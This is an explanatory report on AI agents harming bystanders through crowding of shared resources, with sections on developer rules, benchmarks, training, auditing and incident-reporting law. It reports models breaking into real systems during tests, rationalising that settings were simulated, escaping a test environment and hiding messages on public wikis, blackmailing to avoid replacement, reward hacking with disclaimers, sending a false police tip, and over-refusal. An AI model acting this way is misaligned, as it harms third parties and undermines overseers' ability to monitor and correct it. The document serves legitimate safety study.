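However, OpenAI made that guidance easier to override. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that controlling side effects used to be a root-level rule, which no user or developer could set aside, and is now a user-level rule, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports a Claude model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change may matter more for bystanders than for users. Users who tell an agent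 not to worry about backups risk their own files, but they risk nothing themselves by telling it not to worry about other patients. Root-level rules against serious harm and lawbreaking still apply, but they don't cover an agent that holds two spare appointments.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on weighing costs and benefits, including how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is asked to do. It compares Claude to a building contractor who gives clients what they want but follows the safety codes that protect other people.

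The constitution also contains a version of the policy view. Anthropic notes that copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers learned in training), so their choices are highly correlated and a consistent mistake compounds. It suggests that the model imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response to all of them. This works well for deciding whether a question about household chemicals is dangerous, but it can miss crowding. If a thousand people ask for tomorrow's first bus, each request is harmless, and the best response to each is to look it up. The model would notice the problem only if it also imagined the thousand copies querying one timetable server at the same time.

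Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* concentrates on human control. The 37-page document, released on 14 September, is intended to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). This requirement would protect bystanders where a suitable rule already exists, such as a limit on requests. It would help less at the invented clinic, where the rules allow holding three slots. Microsoft put the draft out for public consultation, so the wording may change, and we can't judge whether it works from the behaviour of current models.

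All three developers leave the amount of consideration for bystanders to judgement. None sets a numerical limit on the slots, requests or minutes of a stranger's time that an agent may use up. This is reasonable, since a limit of one hold would suit a small clinic but be pointless in a hotel with 900 empty rooms. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

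### What the tests count

These rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Tests of agents' actual behaviour often combine several dangers in one score.

*OS-Harm*, by Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues (2025), tests agents that operate a desktop computer on 150 tasks, split into three equal groups. In the first, the user deliberately asks for something harmful. In the second, an attacker has hidden instructions in material that the agent reads. In the third, everyone means well, and any harm comes from the agent's own mistakes. The models complied with many of the harmful requests but acted unsafely only occasionally in the third group. Compliance with harmful requests is weak evidence of how agents treat bystanders, because an agent could refuse every such request and still crowd other patients out of a clinic's calendar. Even the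 third group mixes harm to strangers with harm to the user, such as a lost file.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) came closer to the problem in *Just Do It!?*, which studied "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or appropriate in context. Their 90 desktop tasks cover requests that are harmful in context, leave something important unclear, or are contradictory or impossible. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, showed the tendency in 80.8% of cases on average. Adding cautionary instructions lowered the rate but left a substantial risk. The researchers found that agents often focused on how to carry out a request rather than whether they should.

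The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this behavior, so the rate of four in five may not hold for ordinary tasks. The models are also several generations old. Many of the failures would hurt only the user or nobody, such as when an agent pretends to have done something impossible.

*Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a benchmark for robots. The team generated situations from hospital injury reports and pictures of real scenes, then asked models whether an action would be desirable. With the best set of written principles, which a model had helped to generate, answers matched people's judgements 84.3% of the time. Injury reports are a good source for studying bystanders because they include anyone who got hurt, whether or not they owned the machine. However, the models only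 answered questions, and a robot that correctly judges a hot pan near a toddler to be dangerous may still put one there while working through a long list of chores.

Some studies do measure what happens to others. Ezaki and colleagues recorded the journey times of people who shared roads with agents, and *The Helpful Agent Problem* recorded damage to other agents' resources. The table shows how much the tests differ.

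| Test | Source of the danger | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, first group | A malicious user | Compliance with a harmful request |
| OS-Harm, second group | An attacker's hidden text | Obedience to the wrong person |
| OS-Harm, third group | The agent's mistakes | Unsafe actions, whoever suffers |
| *Just Do It!?* | An unsuitable or unclear request | Pursuing the goal regardless |
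| ASIMOV | A physical situation | Agreement with human judgements |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Many agents choosing alike | Journey times, including people's |

Only the last of these would detect a burden that arises when every agent behaves acceptably. A single agent holding three slots would pass the others.

### Five fishers and a lake

An earlier paper, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), tested whether language models could share a resource without exhausting it. Its simulation, GovSim, has three settings, one of which is a fishery. Five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches and can then talk to one another. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity.

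Each agent can sustainably take 10 tons a month, because the 50 tons left in the lake grow back to 100. Taking 12 tons each looks harmless in the first month, when the lake is full, but it leaves 40 tons, which grow to only 80. After the second month, 20 tons remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, which empties the lake.

Most models exhausted the resource, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. The models did significantly better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea moral philosophers call universalization. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the improvement is still a useful example of how a prompt can change behaviour.

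However, besides encouraging moral reflection, the prompt gave agents the largest catch each could take without shrinking the stock, as calculated by the simulation. They therefore didn't have to work out how quickly fish reproduce or how much five agents could take. Real agents seldom get such a number. A booking agent told to imagine everyone holding three slots would also need to know that the clinic has 40 slots and that thirteen other agents are looking.

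The same advice can fail in other settings. Ezaki and colleagues' routing agents crowded onto one road after a similar warning. Every agent in the fishery should take less, whereas the routing agents should spread out across the roads. An agent that imagines everyone acting alike can see that a crowded road is bad, but not whether it should be one of those who switch. The clinic's agents face both problems, since they should all hold fewer slots but check the calendar at different times.

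The fishers also had a personal reason for restraint, because each wanted fish the next month. An agent that limits its use of a lake it depends on might not show the same restraint with a server it will visit only once.

### Noticing a risk without acting on it

Training an agent to notice bystanders helps only if noticing changes what it does. Anthropic found a gap between noticing and behaviour after Claude models took unauthorised actions on real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation. Anthropic diagnosed both "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

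The tests ran without the usual safeguards and the model was asked to behave aggressively, so Anthropic considers the same conduct unlikely in ordinary use. Its follow-up experiments still show how attention to other people can fail. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in its trace and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible real-world harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

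The researchers also showed the model's tool outputs, one at a time, to separate copies of the model that had not seen the rest of the trace. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the original seems to have been able to recognise one but to have used that ability less well during a task. Similarly, a booking agent could answer a question about fairness to other patients very well, yet forget about them while comparing slots. Anthropic mentions a business test in which Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing at customers' expense, although it had previously called the practice unethical.

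Claude Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the task allowed it to act there. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this, it went ahead much less often. An agent like this might follow a notice on the clinic's page asking automated visitors to hold only one slot. If a model finds reasons to disregard such clues, the clinic's calendar would have to enforce the limit.

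OpenAI has noted that persistence is useful but can amplify misalignment. An agent that gives up at the first error is a poor assistant, but the persistence that makes it try again after several failures also makes it send more requests to a struggling server, or replace a wiki page that a moderator has just deleted. Developers can't simply remove persistence without making the agent less useful, so they have to teach it to distinguish technical faults from other people's objections.

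### Behaviour in settings that look simulated

Anthropic simulated the most serious incident to compare models. Claude Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated.

The agents were right that nobody was at risk, which makes the result hard to interpret. They might have refrained if someone could really have been hurt. But they may also have adopted the belief because it let them carry on, as Mythos 5 apparently did despite evidence against it. A test in a simulated world cannot easily distinguish these explanations, because careful and careless models would both correctly conclude that nobody is at risk.

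Believing it is in a simulation can also make a model look safer. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in 55.1% of the cases where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the cases where it stated that it was being tested. Blackmail is deliberate harm, unlike holding too many appointments, and a model's stated belief may not be its true one. Still, the two experiments together show that a score from a simulation could be too high or too low.

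OpenAI requires its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, even if the task appears to be a test. The 2026 edition of its rules keeps this requirement at root level. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action could be just as real. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its model to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real.

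Careful wording of the task can also help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but a model that trusts the false claim may infer that the websites it sees are fake. By the same reasoning, "do not submit any form" is safer than "these forms are only for practice", and the safer wording might have made a difference when a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

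### Training with written principles

Developers can use the written rules as training material. In the method introduced by *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model criticises its own answers against a written principle, rewrites them, and learns from the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its preferences become the reward for further training.

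OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a model to recall the rules it should follow while it reasons. The developers first generate examples in which a model reasons about the relevant rules with their text in its prompt. They then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory. A second model, which can read the rules, then scores the trained model's answers.

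Both methods train on judgements of how well an answer fits the text. This takes relatively little human work because a model does most of the grading. One principle can also cover situations that nobody listed. For example, "Leave shared things as available as you found them" applies to a meeting room, a fire door and a calendar.

The weakness of this method is that the grading model must also interpret the principle. If both models count only disruption to the user, training will reinforce the neglect of bystanders. Sample cases can correct this if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new cases in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. In a useful example for booking agents, the patient would have a good reason to hold several appointments and the clinic would have only a few left.

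Anthropic's incidents show another limitation, which is that a model can learn a principle and still reason its way to the conclusion that it doesn't apply. Claude Mythos 5 maintained that there were no third parties, so more text about respecting them would not have helped much.

### Grading examples of behaviour

Developers can have people or models grade examples of an agent's work instead of relying on a principle. The agent learns to produce more of what received high grades. This can teach habits that are hard to define, such as how long to wait before retrying a busy page.

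Grading is slow when the agent takes many steps. If a person needs 20 minutes to review one long trace, 10,000 traces take more than 3,300 hours. Developers can use another model as the grader, but this brings back the problem of interpretation.

A grader can also judge only what is in the trace. It would probably grade three holds the same whether the calendar was empty or nearly full, unless the agent had looked up the number of free slots or the grader had the clinic's log.

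Grading may also reward an agent for only appearing considerate. Anthropic reports that a model in training exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Partly for this reason, the company undid three days of training and changed the environments involved. A reward for communicating side effects could similarly teach an agent to end each booking with a paragraph about the possible inconvenience to other patients while still holding just as many slots.

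Bai and colleagues report that raters in Anthropic's earlier work often favoured evasive replies to harmful requests, which made the resulting assistant less useful. Raters who fear a public complaint may be similarly biased towards an agent that does nothing.

### Training among simulated people

A simulated environment can reveal effects on bystanders that a trace leaves out. Developers could build a copy of the clinic with 40 slots and simulated patients, let the agent book appointments there, and count how many patients fail to get one. If 4 patients in 100 fail without any agents and 12 fail when agents are present, 8 more patients go without an appointment because of the agents. Developers can then include that loss in the agent's reward, even if all its own bookings succeeded.

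In *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, an early benchmark built from 134 text adventure games. They labelled its more than half a million scenes for harm, including harm to other characters. They found some tension between scoring highly and behaving ethically, but also methods that improved the trade-off. The games are a favourable setting for testing whether agents can take bystanders into account, because characters in a novel-like game are easier to notice than a patient who never appears in the agent's input.

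A simulation meant to teach an agent about crowding should contain many copies of that agent, so that a change in the policy changes all of them at once. If fourteen copies each hold one slot instead of three, 26 slots stay visible, the measured loss falls, and training reinforces the new policy. This training may fail when the copies meet agents from another company.

Mistakes in the scoring can undo the benefit. Suppose the simulation scores agents on the average time that patients take to book. If eight patients take 2 minutes each and two take 30, the average is 7.6 minutes. If the agents block so many slots that the two slow patients give up, and the simulation counts only successful bookings, the average falls to 2 minutes and the agents get a better score for driving patients away.

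Errors like this are common enough to be a serious concern. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use.

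Anthropic trained a model on 80 training environments that it knew were open to cheating, to find out what such flaws can do. The model came to pursue high scores strongly and would take potentially harmful actions to get them. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, it attacked outside systems. The same model before this training and several publicly available models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that such training can make an agent reckless towards third parties, though Anthropic had concentrated the flaws on purpose and another language model simulated all the tool results.

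Anthropic found that adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training, which may explain part of the improvement in its newer models. It found no single root cause for the bias, which did not increase during the training runs it examined. An environment full of simulated patients might also work, but the result doesn't show this, because the added environments addressed how models reason and whether they cheat.

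### Rewarding an agent for stopping or asking

An agent that earns points only for finishing has a reason to continue even when it suspects a problem. Suppose that finishing without burdening anyone earns 1 point, finishing and burdening someone costs 3, and stopping to ask earns r. If the chance of burdening someone is p, the expected reward for continuing is

(1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p

The agent does better to ask when the risk r exceeds this threshold. The threshold depends on the reward for asking, and a small change in that reward can turn a reckless agent into one that asks too often. With no reward for asking, the agent asks only when the risk exceeds 25%. With a reward of 0.8, it asks above 5%, and with a reward of 0.95, it asks above 1.25%, which may mean asking in almost every task.

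The agent's behaviour also depends on how many burdens the developers detect. If they miss half of them and award the full point in those cases, the expected reward for continuing is 1 − 2p. Since asking earns 0.8, the agent then continues whenever the risk is below 10%, which is twice the intended threshold. Harm to bystanders is particularly easy to miss, so this method would tend to make agents take too many risks with bystanders, even if it made them suitably careful with their users.

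Such a reward takes less work to add than a detailed simulation. The developer needs tasks in which stopping is the right answer, mixed with similar ones in which it is not. Otherwise the agent may learn to recognise the type of task and stop automatically. If some tasks are impossible to complete, the agent also needs an honest way to end them. Anthropic says that environments a model can solve only by cheating contribute heavily to misaligned behaviour, and it advises testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they begin.

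The agent also needs a way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took harmful actions after it was unable to abort its task. If a booking agent has a question for its user at three in the morning, it needs somewhere to leave the question, and the software should release the agent's holds while it waits for an answer.

An agent stopping appropriately once is weak evidence that it will do so reliably. An internal Anthropic research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems it was affecting were real. When researchers reran it from earlier points in the same trace, it carried on in most cases. They concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

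### When an agent worries too much

An agent that stops too often to ask about possible harm to bystanders is a poor assistant, and it may not protect anyone. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 everyday tasks would seriously burden a stranger, and an agent recognises 9 of those 10 but also stops in 5% of the harmless tasks. It will stop about 509 times, and the user will have to answer about 56 pointless questions for each useful one. The user will soon approve everything without reading. OpenAI gives this as a reason to avoid asking for confirmation of trivial actions.

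The user also has little reason to say no when an agent asks for permission. If a booking agent asks a patient whether it may hold three slots when few are left, the patient benefits from saying yes, and the harm falls on someone else. Asking works best when the user has information the agent lacks, such as whether the appointment is urgent, but it is a poor substitute for deciding what strangers should have to put up with.

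Research on chatbots has measured excessive caution, but mainly for requests that only sound dangerous. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts for *XSTest*, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them with its original system prompt and 14% without it. In *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), models that refused more of the harmful prompts usually also refused more of the harmless ones (rank correlation of about 0.9).

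The trade-off is not fixed, however. Guan and colleagues reported that training models to reason about the rules made them more resistant to manipulation and less likely to refuse harmless requests. A model that can reason about why a rule exists can identify cases where that reason does not apply. All these figures come from refusals in conversation, but an agent can be overcautious in other ways, such as by waiting ten minutes before every request to a website that has plenty of capacity.

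Stopping can burden people, as it did when Waymo's cars waited for answers in San Francisco. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model should default to inaction when two root-level rules conflict, which is sensible for a chatbot but less so for a robot halfway across a road. Anthropic's constitution treats unhelpfulness as a real drawback. For long tasks, it suggests that the model find ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or make choices that people can easily reverse, and pause mainly just before a destructive action.

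Often the agent doesn't need to refuse or ask, because it can do the task considerately with almost no downside. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, for example, a simple instruction ended the unrequested favours. A booking agent could compare the slots with the patient's diary before holding any, then hold only the best one. It might occasionally lose that slot to someone faster and have to try the next, but the patient would not have to answer a question, and 14 such agents would hold 14 slots instead of trying to hold 42.

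## How could an outsider check that an agent takes care of bystanders?

Suppose a company announces that its booking agents now hold one appointment slot at a time instead of three. The clinic can count the holds in its own log, but the log may not show whose agents made them. The company's traces show what each agent did, but not how many patients gave up trying to book. An auditor needs both sets of records, and a patient or journalist normally has neither.

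### Auditing a booking agent

An auditor starts by listing the shared resources that the agent touches. The developer's list of tools helps, but an entry like "web browser" could cover millions of websites, so the auditor also needs the addresses that agents actually visited. Small sites deserve more scrutiny than their share of the traffic suggests, because a thousand requests a day are negligible for a search engine but could be most of a clinic's traffic. People's attention is also a shared resource, but it is easy to miss because a list of tools doesn't include the people an agent contacts, such as receptionists.

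The auditor then chooses what to count for each resource.

| Shared resource | What to count | Who has the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Slot-minutes on hold, and how many holds led to a booking | The clinic |
| Web server | Requests at the busiest minute, and retries after errors | The clinic's web host |
| Reception inbox | Messages, and the minutes staff spend on each | The receptionists |
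| Corridor | Minutes during which a robot blocked it | The building's manager |

A slot-minute is one slot on hold for one minute. To make one booking, an agent that holds three slots for ten minutes uses 30 slot-minutes, while one that checks the patient's diary first and holds a single slot for two minutes uses 2. The auditor should choose the measures and the acceptable limits before seeing results, because with enough measures, almost any agent will look good on one of them.

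Next, the auditor can test the agents in a simulated clinic, like the one that developers could use for training. The same patients should arrive at the same times in the runs with and without agents, so that any difference comes from the agents and not from an unusually busy morning. The auditor should also vary the number of agents, because hardly any patient would notice the effect of a single one.

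An auditor needs many patients to detect a small effect. If agents raise the share of patients who fail to get an appointment from 4% to 12%, as in the training example, the auditor needs about 180 patients in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If agents raise it only to 5%, the auditor needs about 6,700 in each condition. The real numbers would be higher because patients who compete for the same slots don't give independent results. A fleet could therefore cause the smaller increase at hundreds of clinics without any one clinic being able to prove it.

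Simulated patients do only what somebody programmed them to do, so the auditor should also review traces from real use and ask the people affected. A questionnaire for patients who booked online would miss everyone who gave up. The clinic could instead ask people who phone or walk in whether they tried the website first.

However, people can't report what they haven't noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached had not detected anything. Still, only the German wiki's moderator could have told an auditor how many evenings the clean-up took.

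### What 3,000 clean runs can prove

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a single bad event, such as a false message to a public inbox. If the true rate of bad events is p, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^3000. The auditor can work out how high p would have to be for that chance to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

After n runs with no harm to bystanders, the upper limit on the true rate of harm is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

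A fleet that takes a million comparable actions a day could then cause 1,000 bad events a day and still be consistent with the test result. The true number might also be zero, and 3,000 runs aren't enough to distinguish the two. Lowering the limit to one event a day would take three million clean runs. If one of the original 3,000 runs had gone wrong, the limit would rise to about 0.16%.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 web pages repeated 100 times each, and the agent does much the same thing every time it sees a page, the auditor has tested closer to 30 cases. The limit for a new page is then about 10%. The runs may also not resemble real use, because models sometimes behave differently when a setting looks like a test.

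A small sample can still show that a problem exists. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 35%) and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use. But 43 runs were enough to show that the test needed tighter limits.

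### Anthropic's search of its own traces

Developers have far more traces from past runs than any outsider could produce in a test. The best public example of a large search through such traces is a search for break-ins, but searching for harm to bystanders involves the same difficulties.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began to look for similar cases in 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs, and by the following day it had found three incidents. Anthropic later explained that this search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant traces and had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering files for METR, an independent evaluator, and found that it contained a fourth incident, from January.

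Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million traces, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage selected 9.2 million traces, about one in 52, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. At one minute per trace, that review would have taken a year of full-time work by 77 people. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

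Traces that the first stage overlooks never reach the second. An auditor could read a random sample of the 472 million traces that the first stage did not pass on, but the sample would have to be very large. By the rule of three, if 3,000 sampled traces were all harmless, up to 472,000 bad ones could remain. To reduce that limit to 100, the auditor would have to read about 14 million. It takes less work to plant invented traces that contain known bad events and count how many the search finds. If it finds 80 out of 100, a search that finds 8 real events has probably missed about 2, provided the planted traces are as hard to spot as the real ones.

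The results of a search also depend on what the reviewers are looking for. Anthropic was looking for unauthorised access, which does not include sending a polite message through a public form. The company found the false police tip only on 28 September, almost three weeks after publishing the results of the large search. An audit for bystanders would check the same traces for submitted forms, holds that the agent never released and repeated requests to a failing server. To detect crowding, it would also need to add up actions across traces.

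Models that review traces can be misled by the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic tested such monitors and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the setting was simulated. An auditor could guard against this by having another reviewer judge the actions without the reasoning. Questioning the agent afterwards is not very dependable either, since Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

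Before these incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation traces, after the fact. Sampling works well for estimating how common a behaviour is, but it can easily miss rare events. The four incidents involved seven runs, and a random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of those runs. The company has since added monitors that can block an action as it happens.

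METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents overstepped their task. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch every case if companies applied it. This is encouraging for detecting agents that break rules, but it helps less with crowding.

### Evidence from outside the developer

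The researchers who found the agents' posts on the German wiki published their data. Willison (2026) converted it into a database that anyone can search, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, so someone who doubts the number of edits can count them again.

Only Anthropic and its chosen partners can check the 481 million traces. The company published the full trace of the Mythos 5 break-in but withheld others to protect the organisations affected. In its October account of the police tip and similar cases, Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are fair reasons, but they leave outsiders dependent on the company's summary, which can change. In July, Anthropic called the break-ins closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September, it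 had decided that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs.

Outside researchers can see some of the effects of agents' actions but not the causes. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers followed agents to text-sharing sites that held more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. They could read those messages but not the agents' instructions. The Philadelphia police had even less information. *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them.

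Public incident databases add little to this evidence. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*. The entry's AI-written summary gives the start date as May 2023, three years too early. It lists the general public as the affected party and reputational harm as the type of harm. An auditor who relied on it would not learn that a moderator had lost tens of hours.

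### What an incident inquiry needs

An inquiry has to establish why an agent acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to trace accidents through a chain of causes. It groups the causes into system factors (such as training and standing instructions), contextual factors (such as the task and the web pages an agent encounters), and cognitive errors, which are visible flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The paper doesn't assume that agents think like people.

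In the Philadelphia case, an investigator could classify the gap in the standing instructions as a system factor and the live police page as a contextual factor. Taking an appeal for witnesses to be a practice form would be an error of understanding. Each cause suggests a different remedy, so a company that found only one cause might leave the others unfixed.

Ezell and colleagues list the information that investigators need to test such explanations:

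- activity logs, with the prompts, the outside content that the agent read, its reasoning, its actions and the time of each
- system documentation, with the exact version of the model and a record of recent changes
- tool information, including what each tool allowed the agent to do, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use

One recommendation is to put the less sensitive parts of the logs in the incident report and keep the rest for investigators who ask, since full logs can contain personal data.

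The logs must still exist when someone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. The false tip came from Anthropic's own testing, and its trace was still available 72 days later. Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have deleted it six weeks earlier. Longer storage makes an inquiry easier but keeps private conversations exposed for longer, so Ezell and colleagues suggest extending it mainly for riskier uses, such as agents that can make purchases.

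Their framework suits an incident with one agent better than crowding, which can happen without any agent making an error. Investigators following the framework would request the state of the calendar when each agent looked at it, which would help. But they would also need the clinic's count of all holds, and the operators' clocks would have to be synchronized. If two operators' clocks differed by 30 seconds, the logs could show the holds in the wrong order.

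### From a full calendar to an operator's name

A patient who sees a full calendar doesn't know that agents filled it. To find out who ran them, the patient has to ask the clinic, and the clinic has to work out which company sent each request. Browsers and bots normally send a line of text identifying themselves, but anyone can copy it. The clinic can also check the network address, but an agent may be using a rented server or somebody's home connection.

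Signed web requests are harder to fake. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its own website. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign details of each request, such as its destination and the time. The clinic's server fetches the public key and checks the signature. An impostor who copies the operator's name still cannot produce a valid signature, and the signed timestamp limits how long a copied signature stays useful.

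The Internet Engineering Task Force published a general method for signing web messages in 2024, and in 2026 its engineers were still working out how bots and agents should use it. Some companies had already started, including OpenAI, which began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025. For now, a missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is dishonest, because most honest visitors don't send one.

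A signature identifies whoever holds the key, which will often be the company rather than the person using the agent. That is enough for the clinic to complain about a fleet's policy, but to investigate one booking it would also need an identifier for the agent's session. The clinic could send the identifier and the time to the company, which could then find the trace without telling the clinic who the patient was.

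The clinic also needs somewhere to send the complaint. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires their developers to publish a way for people to contact them, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's sections on transparency and reporting set no deadline for a reply. This contact is for the model's developer, but the fleet may belong to a different business that rents the model. Operators could publish their own contact address next to their public key.

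Identifying agents can reduce their users' privacy. If an agent carried the same identifier everywhere, websites could link a person's visits to a debt adviser, a clinic and a political group, and the person could not delete the identifier the way they can delete a cookie. Identifiers that change with each session avoid most of this, as long as only the operator can connect them. A signature shared by all of a company's users also doesn't single out any one of them, but somebody who runs an agent at home with their own key has a signature that no one else uses.

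Privacy Pass, another internet standard from 2024, instead has an issuer give each user a limited number of tokens that websites can verify but cannot trace to a person. The tokens could limit how many slots an agent may hold without revealing whose agent it is, but they would not help the clinic find anyone afterwards, because they are designed to be untraceable. A website that wants both privacy and a way to investigate has to trust someone to keep a record linking each session to its user and to disclose it only for good reason.

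### Do small harms count under reporting laws?

Three laws now require some AI companies to report incidents. All of them focus on severe harm.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
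| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or bodily injury resulting from tampering with or stealing a model's weights. The second is death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. That incident must also involve certain conduct, such as help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or escape from control. The fourth is deception of the developer that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

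Suppose agents make 100,000 people wait ten minutes longer for an appointment. Together, those people lose almost 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Nobody is injured, and lost time is not damage to property. Even if it were, the loss would be about $333,000 at $20 an hour, far below the $1 billion threshold. Bandwidth bills of $5,000 each would reach that threshold only if 200,000 websites received one, and ordinary crawling is not among the listed kinds of conduct. If a patient died because the calendar looked full, the incident would probably still not count, because nobody had lost control of the agents.

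New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. It aligns some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. If New York counts incidents as California does, the same 100,000 people would go uncounted there. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to report an incident can be a violation.

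The EU's definition is broader. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" could cover the patient who died, if anyone established the connection. The fundamental rights clause does not require a minimum harm to each person, so it might cover an agent that leaked a few personal details about each of many people. A ten-minute delay would not normally breach such a law. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about its agents on the German wiki, so companies may sometimes report cases that don't clearly meet the definition.

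A threshold for total harm would close part of this gap. For example, a law could require a report when one fleet takes up more than 10,000 hours of other people's time within a month. Somebody would have to estimate those hours, which raises the measurement problem again, but a company could at least report its requests, holds and messages.

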